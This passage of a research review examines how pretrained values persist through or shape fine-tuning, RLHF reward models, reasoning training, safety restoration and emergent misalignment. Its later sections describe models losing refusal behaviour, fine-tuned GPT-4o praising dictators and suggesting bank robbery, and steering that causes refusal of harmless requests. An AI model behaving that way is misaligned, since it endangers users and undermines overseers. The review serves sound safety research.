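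Conflict has the best support of the three, because Baines and colleagues changed it while holding the rest of the training fixed. Khursheed and colleagues also suggest that values persisted in some earlier studies because the later reinforcement learning didn't reward the opposite behaviour. But the preference for America declined in their own controls without an opposing reward, so the absence of one isn't enough to preserve a value. Compassion and the philosophy of impermanence also faded without deliberate opposition.

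Conflict can still explain some of these cases if it includes answers that merely leave out a value where it would have been relevant. Coding examples would then be unlikely to weaken a value about animals, because animals are seldom relevant to them. This explanation fits most of the results, but it was made after the fact, and it doesn't obviously explain why two sessions of bug-fixing weakened a preference for American companies.

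The choice of test probably matters as much as any of these. Tice and colleagues ask the model only to choose between two described actions, in situations that closely resemble those in their documents. In Baines and colleagues' experiment, the model that had stopped following the charter could still describe and endorse it in conversation about as well as before. Researchers would have concluded that the value persisted if they had tested what the model said about the charter, but not if they had tested its choices.

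### Added values and values from pretraining

Researchers added most of these values on purpose, and such values may be more fragile than ones a model picks up from ordinary pretraining text. A few thousand synthetic documents repeat a narrow set of phrases, while kindness and cruelty appear throughout pretraining in many contexts. The closest example of a naturally acquired disposition comes from Tice and colleagues' base models, where ordinary web discussion of AI accounted for the difference between 45% and 31%.

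The source of the later data also matters. De la Fuente and Conmy trained both versions of their model on the same answers from Qwen, which presumably reflected Qwen's dispositions before anyone taught it about impermanence. This training could pull the model back towards its original character, but the same data might strengthen a value that Qwen already had from pretraining. Results on added values could therefore make pretrained values look more fragile than they are.

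These experiments also can't establish whether a value that faded was erased or suppressed, because they measured behaviour. The charter experiment offers hints of suppression. When the contaminated model chose between crews, it followed the charter more often if the fair crew cost only a little extra, so the charter still had some influence. In a related experiment with reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning quoted phrases from the charter that it could have learned only in midtraining, but the model still hired the cheapest crew. However, it could have lost the disposition to follow the charter while still remembering the text.

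This is easier to settle for added values, because a fair relearning test needs a comparison model that never had the value, and the researchers started from one. They could give a Llama that never read the animal documents the same Dolly training as the Llama that did. They could then train both on the same small set of documents and see whether the one that had read the animal documents earlier regained its compassion sooner than the other acquired it.

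## Pretrained values that enter through the reward

Pretrained values can shape later training as well as be damaged by it. In RLHF, the reward usually comes from a reward model, which is itself a pretrained language model, so its scores may depend on values that the preference data never addressed.

### What the data targets and what the reward model scores

Developers choose preference data to teach certain qualities, such as helpfulness. Training on that data roughly determines how the reward model scores similar responses. It scores other responses by extrapolating, using the representations it learned in pretraining.

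Suppose a preference dataset contains 50,000 pairs of answers, none of which compares an answer praising independence with one praising friendship. Two reward models built on different base models could agree on every pair, while one gives the independence answer 0.3 more reward than the friendship answer and the other gives it 0.3 less. If β is 0.3, the ideal formula for preference tuning multiplies the odds of the independence answer over the friendship answer by exp(1), about 2.7, under the first reward model and divides them by 2.7 under the second, although nobody targeted independence in either case.

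So developers can't assume that two answers earn equal rewards just because the data ignores the value that separates them.

The formula also includes the starting model's own leaning, as its original odds. If the starting model favours the independence answer by 2 to 1, the first reward model raises those odds to about 5.4 to 1. An assistant and a reward model from the same family could lean the same way, and that leaning would then enter the formula twice, through both the original odds and the reward.

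### Freedom and love

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such biases in ten leading open reward models, six based on Meta's Llama and four on Google's Gemma. In earlier work, some of the same researchers had used reward models to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". A Llama-based model, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, gave its highest scores to "Freedom".

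To measure this more systematically, the researchers used psychologists' word lists for two broad dimensions of value. Agency concerns the pursuit of individual goals, with words like "success", "skills" and "freedom". Communion concerns relationships with others, with words like "love", "friends" and "family". They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, ranked the words by reward, and took the median rank for each dimension.

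When the question was about the best thing in the world, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. The reversal is evidence against the possibility that the reward models simply gave high scores to words that were common in their pretraining text. If they had, "success" would also have ranked high as the worst thing in the world.

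The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If each group's ranks followed a bell curve, a random rank from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

Llama-based models favoured agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models. Their ten highest-scoring tokens still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

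The models also differed on the moral foundations, but these differences are harder to interpret. Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher on the positive questions, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference on care clearly reversed on the negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher whether the question was about the best thing or the worst, which looks more like a reaction to the words than a value.

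Comparing published reward models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the models also differ in size, data and methods. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than eight billion.

### The same difference before reward training

Christian and colleagues next examined the language models themselves, ranking agency and communion nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers. Both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions differed in the same way as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. The difference therefore existed before the models were tuned on instructions or preferences.

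They also found a way to treat the difference between two language models as a reward. Rearranging the ideal formula for preference tuning gives

r(x,y) = β log(tuned(y|x) / base(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

Any two models can go into this equation. If Gemma is the "base" model and Llama is the "tuned" model, r is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

Used directly, this reward mostly picks out junk. Suppose that Gemma answers "Freedom" 5% of the time and Llama 40%, an eightfold increase. A meaningless token whose probability goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has increased a thousandfold, though neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore weighted the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, p for Gemma and q for Llama:

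score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.47 in this example, and the junk token scores almost zero. As a check, the researchers tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared this copy with the original, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

In the comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B on the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first of about 85,500 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also outscored "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 assistants, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. This pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of small models, though this part of the evidence covers only one question and two words.

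### How much preference data shrinks the gap

The controlled experiments give the best evidence that the base model causes the difference. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B assistants, using the same preference data and settings for both. On a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, the gap narrowed over roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same.

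The two reward models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "volunteers". The Llama-based one raised its score for "families" and lowered its score for "accuracy". The data must have contained some information relevant to these words, even if nobody put it there on purpose, but it did not fully override what each model started with.

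In runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew. The researchers estimate that it takes about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the gap. The choice of dataset had little effect.

That estimate doesn't carry over to other models. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and the gap between it and the Llama-based one persisted after training on 106,000 pairs. Christian and colleagues also tested two published reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, which still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers had added a term to preserve the underlying models' ability to generate text. This may also have preserved the underlying models' leanings, but no one has tested that separately.

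The experiments may overstate how strongly the leanings persist through training. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Training all the parameters might overwrite more of the leanings. The researchers also scored single-word answers, although their earlier work found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence from complete responses. Reward models tended to rank text from their own base model, or a closely related model, higher than other reward models did. The effect was small, but it remained when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. It could reflect a preference for a familiar style more than a difference in values.

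Reward models can also pick up unintended preferences from the preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) links several of these to accidental patterns in the datasets and shows that further training on pairs built to counter the patterns reduces them. Developers could use the same remedy for a preference that comes from pretraining, but they would not detect that preference by inspecting the dataset.

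It is less certain how much of this reaches the finished assistant, because Christian and colleagues trained reward models but did not train assistants with them. They point to concurrent work on language models. *Inside You Are Many Wolves* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied trade-offs between values in polite language. There too, the effect of the base model lasted through RLHF, and the gaps between models narrowed but did not close. But an assistant can keep its base model's leanings even if the reward is neutral, so that result doesn't isolate the reward model's contribution. The cleanest test would be to tune one Llama assistant with a Llama-based reward model and another with a Gemma-based one, and see whether the second moved towards communion.

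### A maze of rulers and rolodexes

Much of current reinforcement learning doesn't use a reward model. A program that checks answers to mathematics problems, for example, has no pretraining, so it has no leanings to pass on. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) studied an even simpler reward in *How's it going?* and found that it still engaged something from pretraining.

They wanted a task with as little emotional or moral content as possible. Other narrow rewards have plenty of such content. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, for example, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to betray its opponent and then acted more selfishly in unrelated tests. People write about betrayal and selfishness together, so pretraining could easily have linked the two, just as it may supply the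 villainous personas that harmful training data can bring out.

Han and colleagues built mazes from office-supply emoji. Moving onto a ruler earned a reward, moving onto a rolodex (a rotating card index) earned a penalty, and receipts were neutral. Several language models learned to find the rulers and avoid the rolodexes through reinforcement learning.

The researchers then recorded the models' activations as they chose their moves. Let g be the average activation for moves that led to the rewarded tile, m the average for the punished tile and p the average for the neutral one. The reward vector is

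v(reward) = g − (m + p)/2

and the punishment vector is the same with g and m exchanged:

v(punishment) = m − (g + p)/2

Adding the punishment vector to a model's activations in tasks unrelated to the maze made the model describe itself more negatively, express less confidence, repeatedly abandon its line of reasoning and refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Adding the reward vector had the opposite effects. Even without steering, activations on mathematics and general-knowledge questions pointed further along the reward vector when the model's answer was correct, including among answers given with similar confidence.

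Han and colleagues call the axis between the two vectors "functional welfare", meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the system relative to its goals. The term refers only to the representation's role in behaviour, and they do not claim that the models experience anything.

### Evidence that the axis came first

The same vectors also changed sentiment, confidence, backtracking and refusal when the researchers added them to versions of the models without maze training. This happened even in models that had only been pretrained. If maze training had built the axis from nothing, there would be no reason for the vectors to have these particular effects in models without that training.

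Before training, the axis did not distinguish rulers from rolodexes. The researchers also computed vectors from the model's activations in the maze. These had little relation to emotion concepts before training, but afterward they clearly separated positive emotions from negative ones. The maze training had apparently attached two arbitrary symbols to a direction that already existed, which is why Han and colleagues write that post-training "recruited" the axis rather than created it.

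Several controls support this. The effects remained when the researchers swapped which emoji earned the reward, so they don't depend on anything particular to the ruler emoji. They also held across model sizes, model families, reinforcement learning algorithms and numbers of trained parameters. Most of them persisted when supervised fine-tuning replaced reinforcement learning, which broadens the finding but weakens the idea that reward plays a special part. Supervised fine-tuning involves no reward, so learning to pursue one outcome and avoid another may be enough to recruit the axis.

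Pretraining can also produce a representation that the model learns to use for a particular behaviour only during tuning. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from a base model's activations. Adding it to the reasoning model tuned from that base model made the reasoning model backtrack, but adding it to the base model did not have this effect. By contrast, the maze vectors and their effects on behaviour both seem to have existed before tuning.

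### Objections to the maze result

The vectors include the neutral moves because, without them, the reward vector would be g − m and the punishment vector would be m − g. These are opposites by definition, so finding that they point in opposite directions would be uninformative.

Including p helps less than one might expect. If g, m and p were three unrelated vectors of equal length, the formulas above would still produce two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.5, where −1 is exact opposition. Han replied that the vectors remain nearly opposite when each is measured from the neutral moves alone, as g − p and m − p. This is a good answer, because the same three unrelated vectors would then give a similarity of +0.5. Han added that the three averages form more of a triangle than a straight line, so the opposition isn't perfect.

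The same reader asked two other questions that remain open. The first was whether a trained model regards itself as seeking the rewarded tile. Han had expected it to, but the results were unclear and aren't in the paper. Han tentatively thinks the model doesn't "like" the emoji outside the maze. The second was whether the axis tracks the total reward over a whole run, and Han didn't know. If the axis estimates how well things are going, it should rise as rewards accumulate, so this is an important test of that interpretation.

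The axis may also combine two responses to failure that are worth keeping separate. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a proposal for follow-up work, distinguishes noticing that a task is failing from overreacting to the failure, for instance by refusing harmless requests. The axis is linked to both, so steering a model towards the reward vector might reduce the overreaction but also make the model worse at noticing failure. This is still an open question, but steering in that direction does raise the model's confidence whether or not its answers are correct, which does not seem like an improvement.

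### Welfare or confidence

A simpler reading is that the axis represents how likely the model is to succeed. Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, found a related direction in Qwen3-8B without any reinforcement learning. They wrote conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. To get the direction, they took a paragraph written after the assistant had worked out the rule and subtracted the average activation before the text satisfied the rule from the average afterwards. "Value" here is the reinforcement learning term for the reward a system can expect from its current position.

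Steering towards low value made the model backtrack more on mathematics problems and write longer, more heavily commented code, while steering towards high value made it continue with its current approach. Jiang and colleagues interpret the direction as confidence that the current approach will work.

Training on arbitrary preferences also affected this direction. The researchers used DPO to train 50 copies of the model, each to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from lists of unrelated items. The share of trials in which the preferred word scored highest along this direction rose from 21% to 36.2%. The researchers then asked some of these models to use their preferred word in a program's variable names. The resulting code had fewer comments and type hints, which the training pairs did not cover. Using control words made little difference.

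Raising an option's value in the user's list of items did not make the model choose it more often, so the axis seems to reflect the model's confidence in what it is writing rather than the appeal of the word itself. The maze study's axis tracked correctness even after accounting for confidence, which suggests it contains something more than confidence. No one has directly compared the two axes, which come from different procedures.

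Jiang and colleagues also leave open whether pretraining or post-training produced their axis, but post-training at least changed which prompts score high or low on it. In the tuned model, politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, scored low and precise requests to extract information scored high; the base model showed neither trend.

### Where an ignored value could get in

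These experiments show two ways pretraining can affect tuning. In the reward models, a pretrained preference changed which answers earned more reward. In the maze, the reward was arbitrary, but the model learned to pursue it partly through a representation that already influenced confidence and refusal. Narrow training can therefore have broad effects even when, as in the maze, the reward contains no pretrained preference.

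Neither result means that tuning uses every value the reward didn't target. Christian and colleagues studied agency and communion in detail because base models differed clearly on them, and other values may differ less. Training is unusually likely to recruit a sense of whether things are going well, because that is useful in almost any task. It is less likely to recruit concern for mice in a barn, which is useful in very few.

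The first route is fairly easy to check for a particular value. Developers could write pairs of answers about the barn that differ only in a sentence of concern for the mice, and score them with reward models built on several base models from the same preference data. If the scores within a pair differ, that concern affects the reward, and if the difference changes with the base model, pretraining is part of the reason. The second route is harder to check in advance, because developers can't tell from the reward which representations a model will use to learn it. Han and colleagues could find the axis only by training the models and then looking at what had changed.

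## Safety behaviour lost in later training and restored

Developers often take a model that already behaves safely and train it further on a speciality such as mathematics or medicine. This later training usually contains nothing about safety, so declining dangerous requests is no longer a targeted value, and models often become less safe as a result. Several groups have made such models safe again with very little training, and some conclude that the safe behaviour had remained in the model throughout. The recovery is well documented, but it is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

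### What reasoning training does to safety

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, and developers often teach this with long worked solutions. This training can make a model less safe even if the solutions contain nothing harmful. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) studies this effect in Qwen2.5 assistants, using 10,000 reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged 146 of them, nearly all because a science problem mentioned the poison ricin.

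In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) used another language model to judge how often models gave real help with harmful requests. The rate was 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B and 15.4% for VibeThinker-3B, a reasoning model descended from it.

Part of the loss of safety behaviour can occur without any change to the parameters. Qwen3 models can answer with or without thinking first. Turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter model, though the second increase was just short of statistically significant. Both modes use the same parameters, so erasure can't explain the extra unsafe answers.

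Reasoning models can also be fairly safe. OLMo-3's base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of one set of harmful requests, compared with 7.6% for its finished reasoning version and 3.9% for its finished ordinary assistant. The two finished versions learned from different data, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Both gave more unsafe answers after DPO than before it, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that safety-related values became less prominent in OLMo-3's answers at that stage.

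### Signs that refusal had survived

Li, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, argue that reasoning training masks safety without removing it. Their main tests used four reasoning models. Three are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on long worked solutions to make smaller relatives of its R1 model. The fourth, OpenThinker-7B, started from a safety-trained Qwen assistant. On JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the four gave harmful answers 23% to 45% of the time, which Li and colleagues describe as notably worse than ordinary Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 assistants.

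They first tried changing only the prompt. Adding a few demonstrations of safe answers cut the Llama model's harmful rate from 33% to 17%, but also lowered its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 88% to 77%. Two other kinds of prompt had similar effects.

This trade-off suggested that reasoning might be getting in the way of safety, so they deleted the parts of the network that reasoning relied on most. They scored each weight by its size and the strength of its input:

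score = |W| × ‖X‖

The researchers deleted the weights that ranked in the top 40% on reasoning problems, except those also in the top 30% on safe answers to harmful requests. This made the models clearly safer, while deleting a random 20% of weights had no effect.

The prompting result is weak evidence that earlier safety training survived, because any model that follows instructions well can refuse when a prompt tells it to. The deletions are more informative, but the procedure favoured a good result because it used both test sets. It kept weights that mattered for safe answers to AdvBench requests, and the researchers chose how much to delete using scores on JailbreakBench. A damaged model may also count as safe because it is too incompetent to give a harmful answer.

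### A two-part objective

Li and colleagues then used the pruned model as a guide for repairing the original. They trained small added modules in every fifth layer for 300 steps, with a loss made of two parts:

align = Σ ‖repaired(harmful request) − pruned(harmful request + reminder)‖

retain = Σ ‖repaired(reasoning problem) − original(reasoning problem)‖

Each part compares the activations of two models, summed over the chosen layers. The first pulls the repaired model towards the pruned model's activations on harmful requests, after a reminder not to produce harmful content. The second keeps its activations on reasoning problems close to the original's. At step t of T, the total is

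loss = α × [(1 − t/2T) × align + (t/2T) × retain]

where α sets the overall strength. Only safety counts at the start, and the two parts count equally by the end. The method needs harmful requests but no examples of safe answers.

| Model | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after | School mathematics before | School mathematics after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 Llama 8B | 33% | 0% | 88% | 87% |
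| R1 Qwen 7B | 45% | 1% | 92% | 91% |
| R1 Qwen 14B | 23% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| OpenThinker 7B | 43% | 0% | 93% | 91% |

The repair lowered scores on harder mathematics problems by one or two points. In a medical model, the repair cut harmful answers from 66% to 6% and lowered accuracy on medical exam questions from 77% to 74%. Refusals of harmless requests stayed at or below 4% in the models tested for this.

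These losses are small for the field. *ThinkSafe* (2026) describes a "safety tax", in which restoring a model's safety weakens its reasoning. When Li and colleagues instead trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 50,000 safe worked answers, its rate of harmful responses fell only to 8% and its school mathematics score dropped to 71%.

### Safety that was never there to lose

Li and colleagues mention that the R1 models did not start from safety-trained assistants. So three of the four models in the table apparently had no earlier safety training for reasoning to mask. Yet the repair worked as well on them as on OpenThinker, which did start from a safe assistant. The repair's success therefore can't show that OpenThinker's original safety training had survived. The models might have learned to refuse from pretraining text, which contains many refusals, or from the worked solutions.

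The R1 models are an imperfect comparison because a base model may already have learned from safety data. For this reason, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) left a Qwen3 base model out of their safety tests in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*.

A rival explanation, proposed by Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, is that the structure of the reasoning itself causes the loss. They made models safer by teaching them a different structure with 1,000 examples. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) reports that in models that reason about images and text, steering the first one to three steps of reasoning was usually enough to keep the rest safe. Perhaps a model tends to complete a harmful request if it begins by working on it, and to refuse if it begins by considering whether to help.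 This would fit Qwen3's behaviour with thinking on and off. It requires the model to recognise harm, but not to have a separate safety mechanism that reasoning switches off.

### Comparing ways to restore safety

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made assistants unsafe, then compared six ways of restoring their safety. Four are forms of SFT that train a small number of added parameters on safe answers. The other two, DPO and a related method, ORPO, learn from pairs of safer and less safe answers. The researchers tested restoration on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B with 950 examples from 19 categories of harm, and scored the models on 1,900 harmful questions.

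In Llama, DPO restored the most safety in four of the six damaged versions. It also reduced general usefulness the most, measured as average accuracy on four benchmarks. In Gemma, most attempts to remove safety had failed, so there was little to restore, and three of the methods then made the model less safe. Four methods partly restored safety in the one Gemma version that had lost it. The evidence that DPO restores the most safety therefore comes mainly from Llama.

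Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitation through SFT makes a model copy the wording of safe answers, while DPO teaches it what makes one answer safer than another. That may be right, but DPO also had more information, because its training data paired each safe answer with an unsafe one, and it used a lower learning rate than SFT. A second dataset, with 500 examples and fewer categories, worked less well across all the methods taken together. When the researchers repeatedly removed and restored Llama's safety with ORPO, each restoration tended to leave the model a little less safe than the one before.

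Latif and colleagues restored some of VibeThinker's safety with 30 prompts, half of them harmful. Their method creates 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their answers and shifts the model towards the copies that score better, while a penalty keeps its parameters close to their starting values. Unsafe output fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, slightly below the rate of the Qwen model from which VibeThinker was trained, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell from 93.0% to 92.5%. A standard reinforcement learning method with 1,000 prompts reduced unsafe output only to 15.2%.

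The run used only thirty distinct prompts but generated 90,000 answers, which another model graded. The number of prompts is therefore a poor measure of how much a model had to learn. Each method had only one training run.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave an influential early explanation of why safety is so easily lost. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, they proposed that models are "elastic", meaning that after tuning on a small dataset, further training tends to move them back towards the behaviour they learned from their much larger pretraining set.

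They treat training as data compression. A good code uses −log₂ p bits to encode a text of probability p, so an answer with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits. A model that predicts a dataset well can therefore compress it well. A model of limited size can't fit everything perfectly, and fitting a large dataset saves more bits in total than fitting a small one.

Suppose the pretraining data are k times as large as the alignment data, and a small third dataset then disturbs the model. Ji and colleagues derive

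loss of fit to alignment data ∝ k × loss of fit to pretraining data

up to a constant factor. If k is 1,000 and the fit to pretraining text worsens by 0.001, the fit to alignment examples should worsen by something on the order of 1. They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the weaker spring stretches further:

F ∝ |D| × ΔKL

Here |D| is the size of a dataset and corresponds to the spring's stiffness. ΔKL is the change in the model's divergence from that dataset and corresponds to the spring's stretch.

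The derivation of this relation assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another, which gives the latest data an advantage. The relation also predicts that the model will fit both older datasets less well and that alignment will suffer more. But a model could lose its alignment without returning to its pretrained behaviour.

### Experiments on elasticity

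Ji and colleagues tested two predictions. The first, resistance, is that moving a model back towards its pretrained state should be easier than moving it forward. They saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones (backward). Training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets, though some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. Loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so the backward loss may have been lower simply because earlier checkpoints wrote more predictable answers.

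The other prediction, rebound, was that the more a model had learned in one direction, the faster it should revert. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive reviews wrote more positive text at first, but lost this tendency faster before levelling off. A parallel experiment on safety showed the same pattern. Rebound was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, a model that starts higher can drop further, so a steeper initial drop is not strong evidence of a pull towards pretraining.

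A later paper, *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), applies this idea to individual training examples. It proposes that the examples furthest from the aligned model's own predictions cause the most reversion.

Huang and colleagues reproduced the rapid return to baseline, and also found it in models that first learned to misbehave and were then trained on good answers. But the return was rapid no matter how long the first training lasted. The variety of the data, which the spring relation leaves out, also mattered. Models trained on a single stock refusal lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when compared at the same level of safety and when the later data were ordinary instructions.

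Their main challenge to elasticity is that some effects of safety training remain after behaviour returns to baseline. They gave Gemma-2-2B safety training of different lengths, then trained it further until it was no safer than at the start. In one series of runs, the typical probability it gave each token of the original safe answers was 25% in the base model, 32% after 128 steps of safety training and its reversal, and 35% after 1,024 steps and its reversal. A pull towards pretraining can't by itself explain why models with the same safety score differed according to how much safety training they had received.

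The models that Tice and colleagues trained only partly fit the elasticity account. In their main comparison, the benefit of stories about well-behaved AI outlasted tuning, but the harm from stories about misbehaving AI did not. The mathematics experiments in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* also complicate the account because larger models lost less safety, although that training didn't oppose safety as Ji and colleagues' did. Elasticity describes a real tendency, but the ratio of dataset sizes is not enough to predict how much a model will keep.

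### What fast recovery proves

Researchers have long used the term "savings" for faster relearning after apparent forgetting. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) notes that they have measured savings against quite different baselines, including the learner's own earlier progress and models that never saw the material. The choice of baseline matters because a capable model learns many things quickly the first time.

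If a reasoning model that has stopped refusing harmful requests starts again after 100 training examples, that number alone doesn't show whether it retained anything from its earlier safety training. It needs to be compared with a control model that has the same size, general ability, reasoning training and current refusal rate, but no earlier safety training. If the control needs 1,000 examples, the first model needed 90% fewer, probably because some trace of its safety training remained. If the control needs 120, the difference is 17%, which a different random seed or choice of examples could easily produce.

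*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) made this kind of comparison for skills. Starting from the same probability on legal moves, models that had never trained on how to answer check in chess needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had learned and lost it. For subject–verb agreement in small models of web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, so in some cases the models that had never had the skill learned it with fewer tokens.

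In another chess test, some models that had lost the skill resumed training on games with all the examples of check left out. Within 12 steps, their score on king safety rose to between 0.81 and 0.91, while the score of models that had never had the skill moved by less than 0.03. This recovery is harder to explain without storage, because the retraining contained no examples of the skill and could hardly have taught it so quickly.

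In other settings, leaving out direct examples doesn't always prevent a model from acquiring the missing knowledge. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that retraining on related material can teach a model knowledge it never had. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) describes a model that often answered questions about invented authors correctly although its training had left those facts out, probably because it could infer them from similar examples. Without this model as a control, a researcher could have mistaken correct guesses for retained knowledge.

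Few of the safety studies meet this standard:

| Study | Comparison with a model that never had the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | None |
| Latif and colleagues | None |
| Ji and colleagues | None, since they measured loss more than recovery |
| Huang and colleagues | Partial: the base model's first safety training, and models with shorter safety training |
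| *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* | Yes, for chess, chemical notation and grammar |

Outside safety, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) compares relearning with a model pretrained without the target material. Studying a value learned in pretraining would require the same control, which can be too expensive. *UNO* reports no relearning results for its largest image dataset because of the expense of training a model from scratch. Safety is cheaper to study because much of it comes from post-training. Researchers could give two copies of a base model the same post-training, except for leaving the safety examples out of one, and then give both the same reasoning training and the same repair.

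Huang and colleagues repeated the original safety training on models whose safety scores had returned to within half a percentage point of the base model's. The models that had received longer initial safety training became safe again faster. This is good evidence that safety training leaves a trace that behavioural tests don't detect, much as in the spurious forgetting of facts. Experiments with positive and negative film reviews gave the same result.

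However, their experiments used brief SFT at very low learning rates, and a trace that survives light training may not survive a long run of reasoning training. Luo and colleagues found that a small network trained on an artificial grammar at first relearned most of its suppressed rules much faster than a randomly initialised network learned them. After long fine-tuning, they found this advantage only for the rule at the top of the grammar.

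## Misaligned behaviour that narrow training brings out

Fine-tuning can leave harmful representations in a model as well as useful ones. Pretraining text includes many villains and con artists, and in GPT-2 the mechanisms that produce toxic text remained after training that penalised toxic outputs. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of flawed examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated settings. Much of the research is about whether this training creates the bad behaviour or draws on something the model already had.

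### From insecure code to praise for dictators

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for security flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The tuned model then praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave dangerous medical advice when asked about things unrelated to programming.

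The standard test uses eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A second language model grades each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes most nonsense. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers at rates of 20% on those eight questions and 6% on a broader set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

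Results from two control datasets suggested that the apparent intent behind the code mattered. One dataset paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security course. Neither made GPT-4o broadly misaligned on the standard test. The second result didn't hold for Nadaf's smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, which gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on the ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

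*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the finding beyond code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each dataset made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad car advice, it suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it can't simply be a loss of that training.

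Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also brought out misaligned behaviour in o3-mini, a reasoning model. A reward is a number and contains far less information than an example answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the training drew on a representation the model already had.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models, across 13 training datasets, for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. It found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour could misbehave in very different ways. The overall rate also depends on the judge and the questions, and may partly reflect a loss of ability.

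### A feature linked to villains

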